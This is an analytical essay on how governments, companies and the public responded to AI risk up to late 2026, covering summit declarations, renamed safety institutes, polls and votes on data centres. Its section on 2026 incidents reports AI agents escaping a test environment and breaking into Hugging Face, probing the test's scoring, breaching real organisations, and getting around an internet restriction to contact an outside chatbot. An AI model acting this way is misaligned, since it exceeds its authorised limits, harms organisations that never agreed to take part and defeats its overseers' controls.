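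The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, points out that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks and could be sued for leaving one out.

Investors still reportedly asked for almost seven times as many shares as were on offer. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become used to the idea of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity can't avoid that risk by buying supermarket shares instead, because those would become worthless too. Only smaller dangers, such as a costly lawsuit or a new law, make one share a worse investment than another.

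The marketing theory therefore explains the timing and tone of the warnings better than their content. A warning can be both true and good for business, and the motive behind it doesn't determine how dangerous the model is. The theory does point to a risk that people will discount later warnings, as Breznitz's cancelled shocks illustrate. If people hear that a model is too dangerous to release and can subscribe to it by the summer, some will conclude that the warning was never serious, even when the company released the model because of new safeguards. They may then take the same warning less seriously about a model whose safeguards don't work.

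## How governments moved from AI safety to growth

Governments also shifted their focus from AI's dangers to its commercial use, although most of them don't sell AI models. Between November 2023 and February 2026 they held four international summits on AI, each ending with a non-binding declaration. The declarations record what governments were willing to say together, so laws, budgets and the duties of public bodies are better evidence of what they did.

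### Four summits

The British government held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the resulting agreement, as did the European Union (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The countries were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text opens with AI's benefits but mentions investment only once, as a reason why understanding the risks was urgent.

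At Seoul in May 2024, governments were more specific about the dangers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, who described two kinds of "severe risks". A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit, the ministers hoped to have proposals for where to draw the line between tolerable and severe risk. Governments also gave growth more attention. In a separate declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and the ministers gave innovation its own chapter in their statement. China is not listed as a signatory to either document.

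The third summit, the AI Action Summit, was held in Paris in February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and industrial development. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the reliability of information. They didn't mention catastrophic harm. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the French organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector.

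ANI, an Indian news agency, counted 58 countries among the signatories to the summit statement, plus the EU and the African Union. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Law Gazette noted that their reasons were apparently opposite. Twycross (2025), a British minister, later explained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no reasons, but Shivaram (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

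If the British explanation was sincere, Britain refused to sign the declaration because the text was too weak on the dangers of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was not convinced and found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

A year later in New Delhi, 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed a declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026). This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and once in the Paris statement. In a paragraph on security, the New Delhi signatories favoured "industry-led voluntary measures", but their main hope was that wide adoption of AI would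 bring economic and social development.

The New Delhi Declaration contains no investment targets. Investments announced around the summit totaled $200 billion, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

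| Summit | Catastrophic harm | Investment and growth | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Investment mentioned once, as a reason for urgency | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade oversight | Innovation set beside safety | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU; leaders of ten and the EU; China on neither list |
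| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Industry, jobs and investment in sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; the US and UK declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Wide adoption as a source of growth | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, UK and China |

Judging by the summit texts, the shift away from frontier risks came at the Paris summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead places the shift at the India summit and groups Paris with the earlier summits that emphasised those risks.

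Official concern rose and fell much more slowly than television coverage of ChatGPT, and it lasted longer than a two-week freak-out. The Bletchley summit took place almost eight months after GPT-4's release, and ministers wrote their most detailed account of the dangers six months after that.

The declarations are imperfect evidence that governments changed their minds, because the signatories and the host changed each time, and the host had a large say in the theme. A country with no frontier AI company may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it, and any text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all accept will leave out a good deal. But the American and British governments, which warned of catastrophe in the first declaration, also endorsed the last one 27 months later, which does not contain the word "risk".

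### Renamed institutes and postponed rules

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. It would study how criminals and hostile states could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

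The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told it to assess rival countries' AI and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

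If "demonstrable" is read strictly, the new task would leave out the risk that worried the Seoul ministers most recently, because nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape human control. The task would still cover a model's ability to find flaws in software, which investigators can demonstrate. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, nevertheless saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

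President Trump had already revoked the main American policy on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The policy was an executive order that President Biden had signed two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

The EU kept its AI Act but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. It delayed the rules for AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

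These changes reduced attention to different dangers. The summit declarations stopped mentioning catastrophic harm but still covered access and fairness. The British institute kept weapons and cyberattacks in its remit but excluded bias. The EU's delay also concerns everyday uses of AI more than extreme risks. A government could therefore say less about catastrophic risks at summits while its own specialists continued to test for them.

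### The officials' case

Kyle did not present the new name as a retreat. He told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that none of the government's economic plans for AI would be possible unless it could mitigate the risks. On this view, people and firms will adopt AI only if they trust it, so an institute that catches the worst dangers also helps the economy. A small team may also do better work on a few severe threats than on every social effect of AI.

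Kyle also kept the possibility of losing control of AI within the institute's remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this (Kyle, 2025).

Critics replied that the narrower focus left other people unprotected. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the institute would no longer look at bias, and pointed out that AI also affects inequality, jobs and the environment. Kyle answered that other teams in his department dealt with bias. That was a fair answer in 2025, but the government broke up the department in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention who would take over the work on bias.

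The case for faster adoption is that AI could improve public services. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, created an AI Taskforce. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, saw "immense" potential to improve services and people's lives. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* compares the taskforce with the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. Slow adoption does harm people if a tool would have helped patients or shortened a queue. But regulators tested the vaccines before the public received them, so the comparison supports careful approval as much as speed.

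### Why priorities changed

Competition with China best explains the American shift. A month before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that contributed to a 17% fall in shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. DW reports that Vance warned other countries against such cheap options, which he said would chain them to "an authoritarian master". The instruction for CAISI to assess rival countries' models fits the same concern. But rivalry can also support safety, since a government that fears Chinese AI has a reason to test it for hidden weaknesses.

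Some commentators explained Britain's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration as an attempt to please Trump and avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls this narrative "undeniably convenient" and attributes the refusal instead to the government's own hopes for growth. Britain had also delayed a planned AI bill indefinitely. Both motives could have contributed, since both favoured refusing.

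Of the explanations for the shift, economic hopes have the most direct evidence and apply to the most countries. French organisers wanted investment, India's minister publicly tallied it, and British ministers put "growth" in the title of a press release about security. The published record probably understates the influence of lobbyists, because politicians have more reason to hide it than to hide their economic hopes.

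The evidence for lobbying is circumstantial. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the American government, Britain announced its deal with Anthropic alongside the renaming, and the New Delhi signatories preferred voluntary measures led by industry. Governments that simply wanted investment might have done the same without lobbying. To tell whether lobbying mattered, researchers would need to know what the companies asked for and whether officials changed their drafts afterwards.

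Governments may have found it easier to act on these other motives because no visible disaster had occurred. That cannot be the whole explanation, since they had not suffered a disaster before they met at Bletchley either. But if it was part of the explanation, we would expect governments to turn back to safety after serious harm, and Burnham's government did so in late 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times describing AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office. The writer Tom Ough thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to change Burnham's mind.

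Two causes arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much the attack mattered on its own. The letter fits Downs' fifth stage, in which organisations founded at the height of public interest continue to work after it fades. The British institute, founded in the year of the Bletchley summit, is one example. The July reorganisation that put growth at the centre of AI policy also moved the institute into the Prime Minister's office, which may have made its warning harder to overlook.

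### Where governments kept or restored safety rules

The shift from safety to growth was incomplete. In August 2026, shortly after the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can fine companies that break them.

American states also acted while the federal government held back. Illinois adopted a law on audits of AI developers, and California's legislators took up new AI bills in September 2026. That month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it changes what the administration asks of companies without changing their legal obligations.

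By late November, Britain and the United States were far apart on AI policy. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Trump's aim of winning the race against China with Burnham's warning that AI could soon advance faster than people could control it. By then, CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. The budget gap is a more concrete sign of priorities than either name, though American companies and agencies also pay for their own tests.

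Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for four guardrails. People must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good. Governments could fairly easily write the guardrails on openness and independent checks into law, but public confidence is an aim with no obvious test.

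In early October, the British government was struggling to agree on how far its domestic AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Later that month, it proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The power would be very broad if Parliament approved it, but enforcing it against an American company would probably depend on that company's business in Britain.

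Before appearing in Parliament on 30 November, Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). But he did not promise a dedicated AI law soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), published two days later, reports that the government will first seek common international standards. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

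## Why alarm returned in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Altman's prediction about attention seemed to be right. Insider.gr reports Bloomberg's view that, for most of two years, the people predicting catastrophe had been losing the argument to talk of the economy, even though models had shown a tendency to scheme. Between July and September, fears of losing control of AI reached many people who had never followed the subject. Stated concern had stayed high through the quiet period, so alarm could return as soon as people turned their attention back to AI.

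### Three months of incidents and warnings

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when hundreds of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR, an independent research group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Earlier warnings had mostly concerned what AI might do, but these incidents had already happened to organisations that had not agreed to take part.

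Also in July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the labs' co-founders, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to coordinate a global slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* This request was more specific than anything in the one-sentence statement on extinction that company heads signed in 2023.

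Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic within a week of Astra's launch in September. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

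Hubinger's estimate is high even among experts. In late spring the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel how likely AI was to cause the death of at least 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr, the median AI expert answered 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered 0.88% and 2.4%. Hubinger's figure was at least five times the median expert's for 2050, though it was for a worse outcome and a much earlier date. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's view that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

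Hubinger's estimate was less surprising than the fact that he was talking about his own employer's products, two months after agents had escaped from a rival's test. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than a third of researchers had already given outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, though without a ten-year limit.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outside evaluators to assess the companies' models. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down.

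By then both companies had interrupted some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, one stage of training for models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

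These pauses were short, and Astra came out six days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had more safeguards, with no end date. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

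Altman had expected people to go back to what they were doing, but in this case his own company did not, at least not straight away.

### What the September polls found

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September covered 1,277 adults. The Straits Times reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began in March. Only 11% saw a positive effect, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. If the August sample was the same size, the standard error of the change is

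√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The rise of 3 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Even if opinion had not moved, two such polls would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time, so the result does not prove a jump. The true change could lie anywhere between a slight fall and a rise of almost 7 points. August is also a poor baseline because the Hugging Face attack was already public.

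Quinnipiac University provides a better comparison because it had asked its question about daily life in March, before any of this happened. In results published on 30 September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. Sampling error could hide a small rise in the share expecting more harm, but probably not one of five points or more.

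The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast also hasn't clearly risen. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The pollsters recruit people differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Americans had relaxed. But most already thought AI was developing too fast well before the summer's incidents.

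Fear for human survival may have changed more. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. When YouGov asked about extinction in 2023, the shares were 18% and 28%. Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with, because a system can "potentially threaten" human survival without being likely to end it. But the 27-point gap between the combined totals is large for a difference in wording, and the summer's news was more likely to increase this fear than any other.

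| Opinion | Earlier result | September 2026 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% in August (The Straits Times on Reuters/Ipsos) | 39% | Same pollster and question |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% in March (Quinnipiac University) | 53% | Same pollster and question |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% in May (YouGov) | 64% (Labow on AP-NORC) | Different pollsters |
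| Concerned that AI could end or threaten humanity | 46% in 2023 (YouGov) | 73% (Quinnipiac University) | Different pollsters and wording |

Attention is easier to establish. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Most people who wanted a change wanted AI to slow down rather than stop. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News, which surveyed 2,051 adults with YouGov on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow their development of powerful systems and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, a temporary halt that is much easier to support than a ban.

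How important competition with China looks also depends on what people weigh it against. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of other countries.

### Data centres give the worry an address

While warnings about extinction came and went, a dispute grew more slowly over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of adults told Quinnipiac in March that they opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. By August, a survey by the climate news site Heatmap put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Most adults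 polled were already opposed in March, so the July attack cannot have started the movement.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told the magazine that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

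Some opponents of data centres seem to object to AI itself, although a person could oppose one solely because of the power it uses, as they might oppose a steelworks. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that people in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and that some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. President Trump had persuaded technology companies, governors and utilities to promise that data centres would pay their own way. That promise should have reduced opposition if electricity bills were the only concern. It had no obvious effect, but people may not have believed it.

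Data centres also give worried people a way to act, because a town can refuse planning permission for one even though it can't stop OpenAI from training a model. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). In May, two thirds of Americans polled by CBS News (2026) said government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

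This probably explains much of the difference between alarm that fades and opposition that lasts. Downs expected interest in a problem to fade when most people do not suffer from it. Few Americans suffer noticeably from a risk of extinction, but households get an electricity bill every month, whatever is in the news.

### The November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centres, by Ballotpedia's count (other trackers give slightly different totals). Opponents of development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large projects.

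Ohio had 21 of the contests. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities and bans on data centres using more than 25 megawatts in four others. The bans in Urbana and Hubbard passed with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

These towns were not typical, because more than half of the measures nationwide began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes tended to take place where somebody had already organised against a project. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a smaller majority in a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October, in which 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. Spending by technology companies did not overcome the opposition. Mother Jones cites an estimate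 that the companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, although it comes from a group that opposes data centres.

AI's effect on the races for Congress and for governor is much harder to judge. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Yet Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove the vote for only 1%, the lowest of any option. These results can both be right, because voters who rate issues one at a time can call several of them major, but must pick one when asked what decided their vote. Cygnal's figure fits the earlier polls in which few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

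Cygnal's respondents still wanted action on AI. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won. Sherrod Brown, who called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", took Ohio's Senate seat by 50% to 45.1%. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on construction and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott. Abbott had promoted the state as a centre of AI development but later stopped new permits. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* quotes an investment strategist, Aidan Yao, who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

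Yao's reading goes too far. Democrats were winning almost everywhere, including in places where data centres were not the main issue. Voters told exit pollsters they cared most about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Brown, a former senator, was also well known in Ohio.

Spending on candidates is also hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI political groups had lost nine. But AI money supported both sides of the argument over regulation. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, backed 17 candidates who favoured stricter rules, and ten won (59%). Leading the Future, which opposed strict rules and had support from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, backed 48 candidates, and 41 won (85%), according to NDTV Profit's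 *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates, however, had safe seats. Both networks also largely withdrew from direct support in general-election races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, so the November results were a weak test of either network.

The election took place about eight weeks after Coxon's resignation and sixteen weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll still thought AI would do society more harm than good. This shows persistent concern rather than a lasting reaction to the summer's events, because majorities were just as gloomy in March about AI's effect on their daily lives. Arkansas and North Dakota were due to hold more local votes in December.

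### Sensitisation and its rivals

If the July attack sensitised people, they should have become more worried about AI in general and reacted more strongly to later, smaller incidents. Two results from the Quinnipiac poll count against the first prediction. The result on daily life was unchanged, and even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about agents doing so on their own.

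The second prediction fits events better, at least inside OpenAI. The September incident, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot, was far less damaging than hundreds of agents breaking into a company, yet it seems to have led to the broader pause. That is consistent with sensitisation, but a sensible company would respond the same way to a more capable model and fresh evidence that its controls could fail, so this one case can't show that sensitisation was the cause.

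Another explanation is that people believed the insiders. Coxon gave up a job to make his warning, which makes it harder to dismiss as advertising. Although 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders, a researcher who resigns in protest may gain credibility from that distrust. The timing also fits this explanation, since the warnings made headlines just before the September polls. Nobody can tell from these polls whether the warnings would have raised alarm without the attack. Similar warnings had failed to hold attention before 2026. The attack made them easier to believe, and the warnings gave people an idea of what the attack might mean. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people an account of the attack, others Hubinger's estimate, and a third group both.

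People also tend to respond more to a particular victim than to a statistic. This helps explain opposition to data centres, because the people with higher bills or a noisy building next door are voters or their neighbours. It explains little about the fear of rogue agents, since the victims in July were organisations that most Americans had probably never heard of.

The polls most strongly support personal economic stakes as an explanation. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while views did not closely follow age or party. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that younger union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just begun. Worry about jobs also lasted through the years when people talked less about extinction. But the link may run in both directions, because someone who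 already dislikes AI may expect the worst of it everywhere, including at work.

Economic worry cannot explain the timing, though. The Chapman University survey of American fears ran from 7 to 21 April, three months before the attack, and 49.7% of its 1,221 respondents were already afraid or very afraid of AI's effect on the economy. Slightly more, 51.9%, feared that AI would harm politics. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that this was the first time AI appeared among Americans' ten greatest fears, but the survey had not asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking does not show a sudden rise.

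Alarm about AI may increasingly depend on party. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. In September, AP-NORC put those shares at 76% and 54%. The comparison across pollsters is rough, but it suggests that the gap widened mainly because Republicans became less alarmed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Trump had rejected a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him.

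Data centres have not divided the parties in the same way. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions. If party loyalty had created the opposition, Republican towns should have sided with the president. They may still do so, now that Democrats have won elections on the issue.

Fear of losing one's job or paying more for electricity therefore best explains why the opposition is so widespread and persistent. The incidents and the insiders' warnings explain why so many people were talking about extinction in September.

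### Did people use AI less, or invest less in it?

There is little sign that alarm reduced the use of AI. Anthropic's run rate kept growing in October, the month after its researchers warned of extinction. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was deeply concerned about what AI does to children and angry that Trump opposed regulating it. She also regularly uses AI to write assignments and tests.

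The November votes unsettled investors, who were counting on new data centres, but their reaction was too brief to hurt Anthropic's share sale two weeks later.

Construction had barely slowed by the election. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects. Their combined capacity was 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies still expected to bring into operation by 2027. A ban in one town often sends the developer to another. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects faced delays, and some of these sites would fall below the 25-megawatt limit in Ohio's partial bans. However, replacing a one-gigawatt centre would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts, and each could face local objections.

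A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Texas has roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate cited by The Free Press Journal. If Hinojosa imposes her moratorium, it will affect the supply of computing power far more than the 300 earlier bans did.
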